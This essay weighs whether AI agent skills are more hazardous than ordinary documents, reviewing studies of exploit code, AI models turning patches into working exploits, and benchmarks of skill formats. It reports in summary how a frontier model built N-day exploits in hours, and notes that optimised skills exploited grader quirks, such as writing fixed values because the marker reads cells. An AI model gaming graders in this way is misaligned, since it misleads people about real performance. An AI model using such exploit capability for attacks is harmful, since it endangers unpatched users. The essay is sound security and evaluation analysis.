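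Its other main result is more relevant to skills. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the ratio was nearly 30. Every flaw in the study had a public CVE entry, so this compares a document accompanied by runnable code with a document alone. The result is a rough real-world analogue of the difference between success with a skill and success with an ordinary document.

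But much of that difference may arise because people write exploits for flaws that are worth exploiting, such as those in popular software, and attackers would presumably have favoured many of the same flaws anyway. The comparison of exploit-first and patch-first flaws has a similar weakness, since a flaw that already has an exploit when the patch arrives may have interested attackers for longer. A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing. The first volume of the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, reported that detected attacks rise fivefold when exploit code comes out. But half of exploits appear within two weeks of the flaw's publication, so news of the flaw could account for some of the rise.

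More recent evidence suggests that a larger supply of exploit code does not necessarily lead to more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, so they could repair their software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China, but the number that attackers exploited did not change measurably.

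One explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the flaws they expect to gain most from, so most additional exploits go unused. But only about six or seven of the firms' newly disclosed flaws a month were attacked within three months, so Mosk could rule out a doubling but not a smaller increase. Attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview during the study.

Recorded attack dates can also be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced such dates to their sources and found that one data collector had been recording the publication of exploits as attacks. This error affected 40% of the attack dates in their own first measurement, and it would make publication appear to trigger attacks immediately. Many other dates showed only when a catalogue had listed a flaw. Cyentia is less exposed to these problems because it relied on sensors, whereas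 Mosk used catalogues and acknowledged that they record when an attack became publicly known.

Releasing an exploit before users can patch probably helps attackers, and the claim that it speeds up defence has little support. A skill could remain a hazard for longer, because an exploit loses its value as people install the patch, whereas a skill that teaches a general method of attack doesn't depend on any single flaw.

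### Small models and isolated code

Until recently, a vulnerability report was much less dangerous than an exploit because turning a report into an exploit required scarce expertise. If an AI agent can do this, the same report becomes more dangerous even though its text is unchanged.

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort responded with an early test of whether cheap models could recognise the security flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix such flaws, and described the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave the vulnerable piece of code from each program to eight models, most of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply.

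All eight models found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had been Anthropic's main example. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results were mixed on a subtler flaw that had survived in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. One model reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning, another reconstructed part of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

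Fort concluded that much of the ability to find flaws lies in the system around a model, and that Anthropic's account overstated how exclusive that ability was. Critics replied that giving the models isolated code had supplied much of the answer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likened the difference to finding a needle in a haystack versus telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* pointed out that the models had also received hints about what to look for.

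A follow-up test gave the critics more support. Fort showed six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time. Anyone using a tool with that many false alarms would have to sort through a lot of useless reports.

Fort had acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what these models could do with a whole program and no hints, but argued that a well-designed search system would narrow the code down in the same way before calling the model. In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reported that the company's full system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. This is evidence that the system AISLE's experts built works, but little evidence of what a small model can do by itself.

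The critics were right about discovery, but their objection makes the test more relevant to information hazards, because readers of a detailed vulnerability report also learn where to look and what kind of mistake to expect. Fort had, in effect, imitated giving a cheap model a good report, and the model usually understood the problem. Attacking a flaw takes much more than understanding it. When Fort described the program's defences, the models suggested plausible attacks, but nobody ran any of them.

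### From patch to working exploit

In June 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested the later steps on N-days, which are flaws that the vendor has disclosed but some users haven't yet patched (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Attackers have long compared the old and new versions of a program to work out what flaw a patch fixed. The work used to be slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

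The researchers gave their models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows. A model first had to write code that crashed the unpatched version but not the patched one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that took control. The models had ordinary command-line tools and no internet access.

| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
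|---|---|---|
| Materials | Changed source code, component name, severity rating, old and new builds | Old and new binaries, an analysis of the differences, Microsoft's advisory |
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time to the first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

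Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour, and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Mozilla publishes changes to its source code before releasing them, so the fix for the flaw used in that first exploit was visible 18 days before users could install it. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Even on a fast schedule, a Windows patch typically takes a week to reach 90% of an organisation's devices, partly because IT staff must test it first.

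Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues noted that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

These are laboratory results, and Anthropic was testing its own models. The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows ones required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. A real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Anthropic turned off the safeguards on its public models for the test, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same results.

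The experiment also did not show that prose alone is enough. The models had no advisory in the Firefox test, and in the Windows test they had one alongside the program files, so the text's contribution is unknown. In both tests, the models had material that a vendor releases, or exposes, in the normal course of fixing a flaw. Such material is easy to find. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes were public before the flaw had a CVE entry, by a median of 18 days.

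For someone with a model as capable as Mythos Preview, a ready-made exploit for a flaw the model can exploit itself saves some hours and perhaps $2,000. A few years ago, it might have saved weeks of expert work. A written report of the flaw is now more hazardous in this person's hands, so the difference in hazard between the report and the working exploit has shrunk.

If an agent can do nearly as much with a patch as with a finished procedure, the procedure's format adds little, which supports the document view. But the sceptic cannot then rely on how society has coped with advisories and patches so far, because until recently their readers needed time and expertise to use them. Nor can vendors simply stop publishing patches, since defenders need them more than anyone.

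### How much depends on the model

This applies only if the agent can build the exploit, and most of the models in these tests could not. With the same files, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the 21 Windows flaws but completed no exploits.

Two other benchmarks showed the same divide on a larger scale. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, so they all start with the same information. Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also took full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41, and no other model did so with the standard harness. One other model did so for two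 flaws with a proprietary harness.

In ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, the models received even more help, including a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw within two hours in 157 cases, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15.

Anthropic had an interest in these results, but an outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), largely supported them. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance in finding flaws. Mythos Preview had found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already examined. Fort and Anthropic could both be right, since Fort's test was mostly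 about recognising flaws and Anthropic's strongest results were about exploiting them.

How much a finished exploit helps its user therefore depends heavily on the model they already have. It is a convenience for a user of Mythos Preview, but an exploit for one of the Windows flaws would have given someone limited to Opus 4.8 the part that the model failed to produce from Microsoft's own files in three attempts. A skill that gave a weaker model the missing know-how could matter for the same reason, if the model could follow it.

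This advantage may not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched the cyber ability of Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce Mythos Preview's more recent jump in cyber ability. Cheng and colleagues expected models at that level to become widely available six to 12 months after their May report, a window that opened in late November 2026. Once they are, attackers will need other people's exploits less, and every public patch will be more useful to attackers who have not yet written an exploit.

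## The same text as a document and as a skill

An exploit contains work that an advisory leaves out, so security records can't isolate the effect of packaging. Isolating it requires giving agents the same text twice, once as an ordinary file and once as a skill. He et al. did this with novels in July 2026. Their experiment is the most direct measurement so far of the difference in agents' success between using a skill and using an ordinary document with the same content.

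### One book, arranged three ways

The books and questions came from ∞Bench, a standard test of reading at book length. It has multiple-choice questions in English and short-answer questions in English and Chinese. Each agent got a folder with the book and the questions, and a program marked its answers against a key.

He and colleagues arranged every book in three ways:

- **Raw.** The whole book was in one text file, which the agent could search or read however it liked.
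- **One index.** A script split the book into chapters, or into pieces of about 4,000 words if it had no chapter headings. A single SKILL.md file listed every piece, with a short summary and the names that appeared in it, and the agent opened the pieces it wanted.
- **Nested skills.** Each piece became a separate skill, with another skill on top to direct the agent to the right one. The summaries served as the skills' descriptions, so all of them were in the model's context from startup.

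A language model wrote the summaries, which were the same in both kinds of skill pack. The raw file stayed in the folder throughout, so an agent with a skill pack could still ignore the pack and search the book.

The agents ran in three harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a coding agent called Pi. For comparison, He and colleagues also tested two of the models with a conventional retrieval system, which searches for relevant passages by keyword and by meaning, ranks them and passes the best ones to the model. The model has no direct access to the book.

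Scores run from 0 to 1. For multiple-choice questions, they are the share of correct answers, and for open questions, they reflect how closely a response matches the correct answer.

| Harness and model | Questions | Raw | One index | Nested | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | English multiple choice | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | – |
| | English open | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | – |
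| | Chinese open | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | English multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
| | English open | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | – |
| | Chinese open | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| Pi, GPT-5.4 mini | English multiple choice | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| | English open | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| | Chinese open | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Pi, Qwen3.6-27B | English multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
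| | English open | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| | Chinese open | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

In Codex, turning the book into a skill made no real difference, because the agent could find the relevant passages without the skill's index. The recorded steps show that when it had only the raw file, it searched for the names in each question and read just the text around the matches.

He et al. conclude that a skill helps agents that are worse at finding their way around a document. In Pi and Claude Code, the single index beat the raw file in eight of nine comparisons, but most of the gains were between one and three points. The largest was in Claude Code, where the multiple-choice score rose from 0.74 to 0.87. Scores with the raw file had a standard deviation of almost 12 points between runs there, so even this gain is barely larger than the noise. The results are consistent in direction, but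 the evidence is thin and comes from a single book.

The harness mattered much more than the packaging. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.87 on the Chinese questions with the raw file in Codex, but 0.69 with the same file in Pi. Adding the index in Pi raised the score by less than 0.02. On this evidence, changing the harness is a better way to help an agent get more out of one document than repackaging the document.

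The index also beat the retrieval system in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, which He and colleagues take as a sign that a skill offers more than retrieval. But the raw file also beat the retrieval system in five of six comparisons. The advantage seems to come from letting the agent look for information itself, which a plain file allows just as well.

In Pi, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.91 on multiple choice with one index but 0.64 with nested skills, although the chapters and summaries were identical. He et al. attribute the drop to the summaries filling the model's context before it had chosen a chapter. The agent scored 25 points lower with the nested skills than with the raw file, so a badly organised skill can be much less useful than the document it came from.

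### Twenty books

In a second experiment, the folder held five, ten or twenty books, and the agent had to work out which one each question was about. Even in the raw arrangement, the agent had a list with a one-line summary of each book.

These are the scores on the English open questions:

| Harness and model | Arrangement | 5 books | 10 books | 20 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | Raw | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
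| | One index | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| | Nested | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Raw | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| | One index | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | Nested | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Pi, GPT-5.4 mini | Raw | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| | One index | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| | Nested | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The Codex agent that had needed no help with one book scored 0.26 on the raw files of twenty books and 0.46 when each book had an index. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real. Without the indexes, the agent used up its context reading through the library repeatedly, and often still ended up in the wrong book. With them, it settled on a book early and used about half as many tokens. Each question cost up to $25 with the indexes and $52 without them, according to He et al.

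Nested skills lost this benefit because the chapter summaries of twenty books were always in the model's context, which recreated the overload that skills are meant to prevent.

The index did not help everywhere. On the multiple-choice questions, the three arrangements scored about the same in Codex and Claude Code, probably because the models had memorised many of the novels. The raw agent answered correctly after a few steps even when it had twenty books to search, far too few steps to have read them. On the Chinese questions with twenty books, the index lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.40 in Claude Code and from 0.29 to 0.14 in Pi. He and colleagues say that the underlying model limits the scores in Chinese, but this doesn't explain why the same model did better without an index.

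### Is it the skill or the index?

A sceptic could reasonably object that what helped the agent in the twenty-book result was a table of contents with summaries and names, which printed books have had for centuries. He et al. did not test the same table in an ordinary text file next to the book, so they measured the value of an index more than that of the skill format.

Vercel's tests, in which an index of the documentation beat skills, came closer to that comparison. By default, agents did no better with the skill than with no documentation (53% in both conditions), because in 56% of cases they never opened it. Telling them to use it helped, but they did better when told to look at the project first than when told that they must use the skill. The index was in a plain file, so an agent can find things easily without a skill.

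Vercel's index and the summaries in the nested packs were both always in the model's context, but the index helped and the summaries hurt. Size is a likely reason. Vercel had compressed its index to 8 kilobytes of file names, which is much smaller than a summary of every chapter in a library.

In *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the business software company Workday isolated the step of finding the right skill. They put a random code in the body of every skill and asked an agent for the code from whichever skill suited a request. In one condition, the prompt contained the full text of every skill, like a stack of manuals pasted in. In the other, the agent saw only names and descriptions, then opened the skill it chose.

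With five skills, all three models succeeded every time in both conditions. With 50, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, found the right code in 13% of attempts when it had the full text of every skill and in 72% when it chose from descriptions. The full text of 100 skills did not fit in the prompt. The full text worked better in only one case, Qwen3-8B with 20 skills (68% against 38%). These are small models with room for only 32,000 tokens, so a newer model could handle many more skills before it had the same problems.

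The skill format does have one advantage over a pile of manuals here. The harness collects the descriptions automatically, so a library of skills from hundreds of strangers has an index that nobody had to compile. That index is only as good as the descriptions, which are often vague.

### Lists, checklists and prose

Most skills, with their numbered steps and checklists, look different from most manuals. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout matters in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*. They took a model-written skill for spreadsheet work and had GPT-5.4 rewrite it as an ordered list, an unordered list, a checklist and continuous prose. A second check confirmed that the rewrites kept the content. Six models then did the same spreadsheet tasks three times with each version.

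Huang and colleagues used the Friedman test, ranking the four versions on every task to see whether any tended to come out ahead. They found no significant difference for any of the six models, with p-values from 0.35 to 0.98 (below 0.05 usually counts as significant). The versions also differed less from each other than repeated runs of the same version did. When they instead changed which model had written the skill, the results differed significantly for five of the six models.

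This is good evidence for the document view, since the prose version was more or less a page from a manual and worked as well as the checklist. But the test covered only one skill and one kind of office work, and it could have missed a small effect. The agents also received the text directly in the prompt, so they never had to find it.

In *SkillPager*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) cut 395 skills into fragments and had a model label each one by its role. The model labelled half of the fragments as explanation or background and only 11.5% as steps. By this count, much of what skills contain is ordinary documentation, although the labels matched human judgement only 79% of the time.

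They then tested how much of a skill an agent needs for a given request, using a second model to judge whether the selected text contained everything necessary. The whole skill was sufficient for 82% of requests, as was a selection of equal-sized chunks cut without regard to structure. Selecting labelled fragments lowered this to 79% but used 47% fewer tokens. The structure reduced the amount of text to be read without making the skills more informative. No agent carried out the tasks, so these figures measure what the text contains, not how well an agent would do with it.

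### When a manual gets in the way

Layout seems to matter little, but Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) found in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* that whether an accurate manual helps an agent depends on the manual. They gave agents 729 office tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow, which handles IT requests; GitLab, which hosts software projects; and ERPNext, which manages things like orders and invoices. The agents typed commands that called each platform's programming interface (API). In some runs they also had the official documentation in a local folder.

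| Model | Documentation | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Without | 73.6% | 76.5% | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| | With | 67.3% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Without | 79.1% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 78.7% |
| | With | 81.2% | 78.7% | 76.3% | 79.2% |

Overall, the manuals made almost no difference. For Sonnet 4.6, they lowered the success rate on ServiceNow by about six points and raised it on ERPNext by about five.

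Bechard and colleagues compared the agent's recorded steps to see why. ServiceNow's documentation is mostly for people who click through its web pages, and its API pages list every available function without indicating which one suits a common job. Agents that read it chose needlessly complicated methods and spent many of their commands on reading. ERPNext's pages each describe one kind of record, its fields and how to create it, which is close to what an agent needs to make the right API call. They also include some internal names that the agent could not have found by exploring the system.

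Other explanations are possible. The researchers point out that ERPNext is less widely used, so the models probably knew less about it and had more to learn from its manual. The size of the documentation may also have mattered. ServiceNow's runs to about 61,000 pages and ERPNext's to about 5,400, and the agents in He and colleagues' study also got lost as their library grew. The effects themselves are uncertain. With 207 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points, so the ERPNext gain could be due to chance. Opus 4.6, the stronger model, showed neither the harm nor the benefit.

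In another test on the same tasks, Sonnet 4.6 could save its own notes as skills while it worked. Its success rate rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow, where the official manual had lowered it, and by 5.3 points on ERPNext. The notes mainly covered pitfalls and which on-screen labels correspond to which API fields. The agent had learned these things from doing similar tasks, so its notes differed from the manuals in content as well as format. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that the content mattered, rather than the format. A technical writer could put the same pitfalls in a manual, but few manuals include them because their writers are writing for people.

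### From novels to dangerous procedures

Suppose somebody has a capable agent and a clear manual for a dangerous procedure. Turning the manual into a skill would probably add little, because a good agent can find what it needs in a single document. Case A in the earlier invented example was similar, since the document accounted for nearly all of the effect. A regulator who worried about the skill but not the manual would miss the main source of the risk.

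Someone who has thousands of procedures and doesn't know which one applies is in a different position, because short descriptions would let an agent pick the right one without reading the rest. This would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Much of the added risk then comes from the collection rather than any one file, so a reviewer who checked exported skills one at a time could miss it. However, a well-indexed archive of PDFs would carry the same risk, so the concern applies to indexes in general.

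As agents improve, an index will presumably start to matter only for larger libraries. He et al. used fairly small models, and a stronger one might search twenty raw books without trouble.

These tests differ greatly from dangerous work. To answer a question about a novel, an agent only has to find the answer in the text, whereas a procedure also has to work once the agent has found it, and its value may depend on whether anyone has tried it. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) also notes that developers designed the skill format mainly for workflows and tool instructions, so a novel is an unusual use of it. The skill packs made from novels contained no scripts and no checks on finished work, which are the parts of a skill that least resemble a book. A skill that included them could add more to a plain document than these experiments suggest.

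## Skills that AI models write

In the format test by Huang and colleagues, which model wrote a skill mattered more than how the skill was laid out. It is less clear whether a model can write a skill containing information that the model reading it lacks, and the experiments on this seem at first to contradict each other.

### The closed loop

Odell, an engineer at the design company Canva, thinks it usually can't. In June 2026 Odell described installing a popular collection of skills on good engineering practice and running the same tasks in Claude Code with and without them. The output was identical. Many such collections looked as if models had written them, and one publisher had accidentally left online a file telling Claude to generate eight categories of skills over twelve weeks.

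Odell argues that a skill consisting only of instructions is almost certainly useless if a language model could have written it, because the model that loads it learned the same things in training. Odell calls this a closed loop. The instruction-only skills that a model could not have written contain private or specialist information, and skills with scripts can be useful for what their code does.

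For dangerous procedures, this argument is reassuring up to a point. A skill that a model wrote from memory would tell that model nothing new, so anyone who already had the model would gain little from the file. The hazard would lie in the model, and deleting the skill would not remove it. (Someone with a weaker model might still learn something from it.)

Odell concedes one exception. A model may have learned the advice to write tests before code but not follow it, and a skill can supply that advice at the right moment. Odell calls this "activation and recall" but doubts it is worth much, because almost nobody who publishes such skills measures their effect. In 880 evaluations by the company Tessl, the largest improvement, from about 52% to 88%, came from a skill for an obscure command-line tool.

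### Skills written without practice

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields, using seven combinations of model and harness. Each agent worked with no skill, with curated skills, or with skills it had written for itself just before starting. A program graded the results.

Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. The gain ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in health care, but agents did worse with the skills on 16 tasks. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the average pass rate by 1.3 points.

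The figure for curated skills is probably higher than most users would see. Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality ratings, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on skills comes from tests in which somebody hand-picked the right skill, whereas agents in practice choose from whatever library is installed. Jiang and colleagues add that the differences between fields may reflect how the tasks were built, how strictly the programs marked them and how well the skills were written.

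Focused skills raised the pass rate by 17 to 19 points, while skills that read like comprehensive documentation lowered it by 2.9 points. But the long and short skills belonged to different tasks. In a later version of the benchmark, where curated skills had a similar average effect, only five of 87 tasks had comprehensive skills, and these added 0.7 points. Concluding much about length from so few tasks would be risky.

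One task in the later version suggests that activation and recall are more valuable than Odell allows. Agents had to use American river records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which named the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method and gave the function calls for it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The method is public, so the models had presumably read about it in training, but they rarely chose it unprompted. A dangerous skill that worked this way would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

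However, a person had supplied that pointer. The agents that wrote their own skills had to work from memory and could not practise the task or test their advice, and few people could write a good job manual under those conditions.

The later version did not remove this handicap. One agent wrote the skills, under instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh agent then used them. All three combinations of model and harness did worse than with no skill, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined some of the runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 they checked from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the skills, so bad advice can't explain those results. In another run, the skill asserted that the measurements in a 3D file were in millimetres. The second agent believed it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (Li and colleagues later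 changed the marking to accept that reading of the file too.)

SkillsBench shows that models write poor skills from memory alone, but it doesn't show what they can write after practising.

### Skills distilled from experience

Huang and colleagues let the models practise first, in a three-stage study. In the first stage, one model, the user, attempts half the tasks in a field, and the software records every attempt, successful or not. In the second, another model, the writer, notes up to three patterns in each record and merges its notes into a single skill of at most 3,000 characters. In the third, the user attempts the other half of the tasks with the skill in its prompt.

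For a writer W, a user U and a field F, the gain is:

gain(W, U, F) = U's score with the skill − U's score with no skill

Both scores come from the second half of the tasks, and W wrote the skill from U's own attempts in F. A negative gain is called negative transfer.

Five models wrote skills and six used them, and a model could do both. They were tested in five fields, which made 150 combinations of writer, user and field. The fields were household chores in a text simulation, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool calling. Skills improved the score in 75% of the combinations and lowered it in 25%. The average gain works out to about 2.3 points, much less than the gain from curated skills in SkillsBench, though the tasks were different. Household chores had the worst results, with skills lowering the score in 47% of combinations.

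The models that were best at a task did not always write the best skills for it. These are the results for spreadsheets:

| Writer | Its own score with no skill | Average gain from its skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.2% | 1.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.3% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 5.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 23.8% | 3.3 points |

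GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from a skill it wrote itself and 14.7 points from one Flash-Lite wrote, although both models had read the same records. Flash-Lite was much worse at spreadsheets, so the value of its skill probably came more from the records than from any superior knowledge.

Huang and colleagues conclude that writing a skill is a separate ability from doing the task, because the writer has to turn records into advice the user can act on. In one pair of spreadsheet skills they compared closely, the better skill described specific failures and how to fix them, while the worse one gave general advice. Writers produced the worst skills from records that contained only failures, but a mix with many failures worked best for household chores, where failed attempts show which actions are impossible.

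It was hard to tell from the text which skills would help. When GPT-5.4 compared 151 pairs of skills, it picked the more useful one 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Where the two differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. Given three criteria, including whether the skill explains why agents fail, it was right 73.8% of the time, but Huang and colleagues had derived those criteria partly from skills whose results they already knew. A reader can see what a skill is for but may not be able to tell how well it works, which would weaken sceptics' argument that anyone can open a skill and judge its contents. However, the study did not test human readers.

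The gains were also fragile. When Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test in Claude Code and Codex, the average gain was only 0.4 points.

### Keeping only the edits that work

Huang and colleagues used each skill as the writer left it, without checking whether it helped. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, added that check and repeated the process many times:

1. The user model attempts a batch of practice tasks with the current skill, and a program scores each attempt.
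2. An editing model reads the records and proposes small additions, deletions and replacements.
3. The editing model ranks the proposals, and the software applies the best few, normally no more than four.
4. The user model attempts a separate set of tasks with the revised skill. The software keeps the revision only if the score is strictly higher than before.
5. If the revision fails, the editing model receives a record of the rejected edits so that it can avoid repeating them.

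The final scores come from a third set of tasks that played no part in the editing. These are the results for GPT-5.5 without an agent harness:

| Tasks | No skill | Skill GPT-5.5 wrote from a task description | Skill an expert wrote | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 77.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 41.8% | 43.2% | 72.9% | 80.7% |
| Office documents | 33.1% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
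| Scanned documents | 78.8% | 89.6% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Mathematics | 37.6% | 40.0% | 38.4% | 66.9% |
| Household chores | 83.6% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 95.5% |
| Average | 58.8% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 82.3% |

SkillOpt was the best method or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness that Yang and colleagues tested. Skills written after practice had the largest advantage over skills written from memory on spreadsheets, where GPT-5.5 gained 38.9 points from SkillOpt's skill and 1.4 from the untested one it wrote from memory.

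GPT-5.5 gained almost eight points on average from skills it had written from a brief description of the task. The description added little new information, so activating and recalling what a model already knows can evidently help. The effect is unreliable, though. The skill that GPT-5.5 wrote for office documents raised its own score by 18.6 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 29.6.

Two further tests suggest that SkillOpt's extra gains came from practice. It scored 47.5% on spreadsheets with a single practice example, 69.0% with a fifth of the examples, and 78.0% with all of them. When two smaller models edited their own skills, they kept between 56% and 74% of the gain they got when GPT-5.5 did the editing, so most of the improvement didn't depend on a stronger editor.

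However, some of the instructions in the skills were specific to the test. The spreadsheet skill tells the agent to write fixed values instead of relying on Excel formulas, because the marking program reads cell values. Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill warns against losing formulas in this way, since users normally want totals to update. GPT-5.5 also started from a suspiciously low 27.5% in Codex, where Huang and colleagues had recorded 53.5% for the older GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. The task samples may have differed, but part of SkillOpt's gain probably came from fixing a mismatch with the marking, so a real user would see less improvement than the scores suggest.

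SkillOpt also needs a scoring program. *SkillOpt*, a shorter account of the work by Microsoft researchers, recommends the method wherever automatic evaluation or a reliable verifier exists.

### When the agent has to write its own tests

*OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a task and its files, researches the subject online and drafts up to four skills. A separate session of the model then writes tests based on facts from the research, such as the known number of rows in a public dataset. The agent revises its skills for up to three rounds to pass those tests.

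On the SkillsBench tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6% and GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 42.1%. With human-written skills, the two models scored 44.5% and 44.8%. Skills written from memory lowered Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points but raised GPT-5.2's by 7.2, which is more evidence that such skills help some models and not others.

The near-tie with human authors is less impressive than it looks, because the agent developed each skill on the same task that it would face in the final test. Yan and colleagues hid the answers and the marking program, but a skill could still contain much of the solution to that one task, whereas a curated skill in SkillsBench has to work for a whole class of problems. In Li and colleagues' clearest success for self-written skills, the skill similarly listed the items that the marking program would check.

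The agent's own tests were also poor judges, agreeing with the real result only 60.7% of the time. Yan and colleagues measured the contributions of research and testing separately on SocialMaze, a set of social reasoning problems, using Opus 4.6:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 81.6% |
| Skill from memory | 74.5% |
| Skill with online research | 80.6% |
| Skill with self-written tests | 80.8% |
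| Skill with both | 82.7% |

In OpenSkill, a skill written from memory alone lowered scores. Adding either research or testing recovered most of that loss, but a skill written with both beat having no skill by only about one point. OpenSkill is decent evidence that research and testing each improve on memory alone, but weak evidence that an agent can match an expert author.

### What a trial adds

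The difference between general knowledge and information gained by attempting a task helps to explain why these studies reached such different results. A model can contain a great deal of information about spreadsheets but lack information about how its own usual methods fail on a particular kind of workbook. Its attempts supply that information, and a later check removes the wrong lessons drawn from them. Similarly, a chemist who knows the textbook still keeps a laboratory notebook to record which step failed with particular equipment and what fixed it, details the chemist couldn't have written down before doing the experiment.

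The models in the original SkillsBench experiment wrote skills without trials or checks, and their skills didn't help on average. The models that wrote skills in Huang and colleagues' study had records of trials but no check on the finished skill, and performance fell in a quarter of the combinations. SkillOpt used both trials and checks, and it improved on the no-skill score in every case Yang and colleagues measured. The studies used different models and tasks, so the pattern is only rough, but it is what we would expect if the useful information comes from trials and checks.

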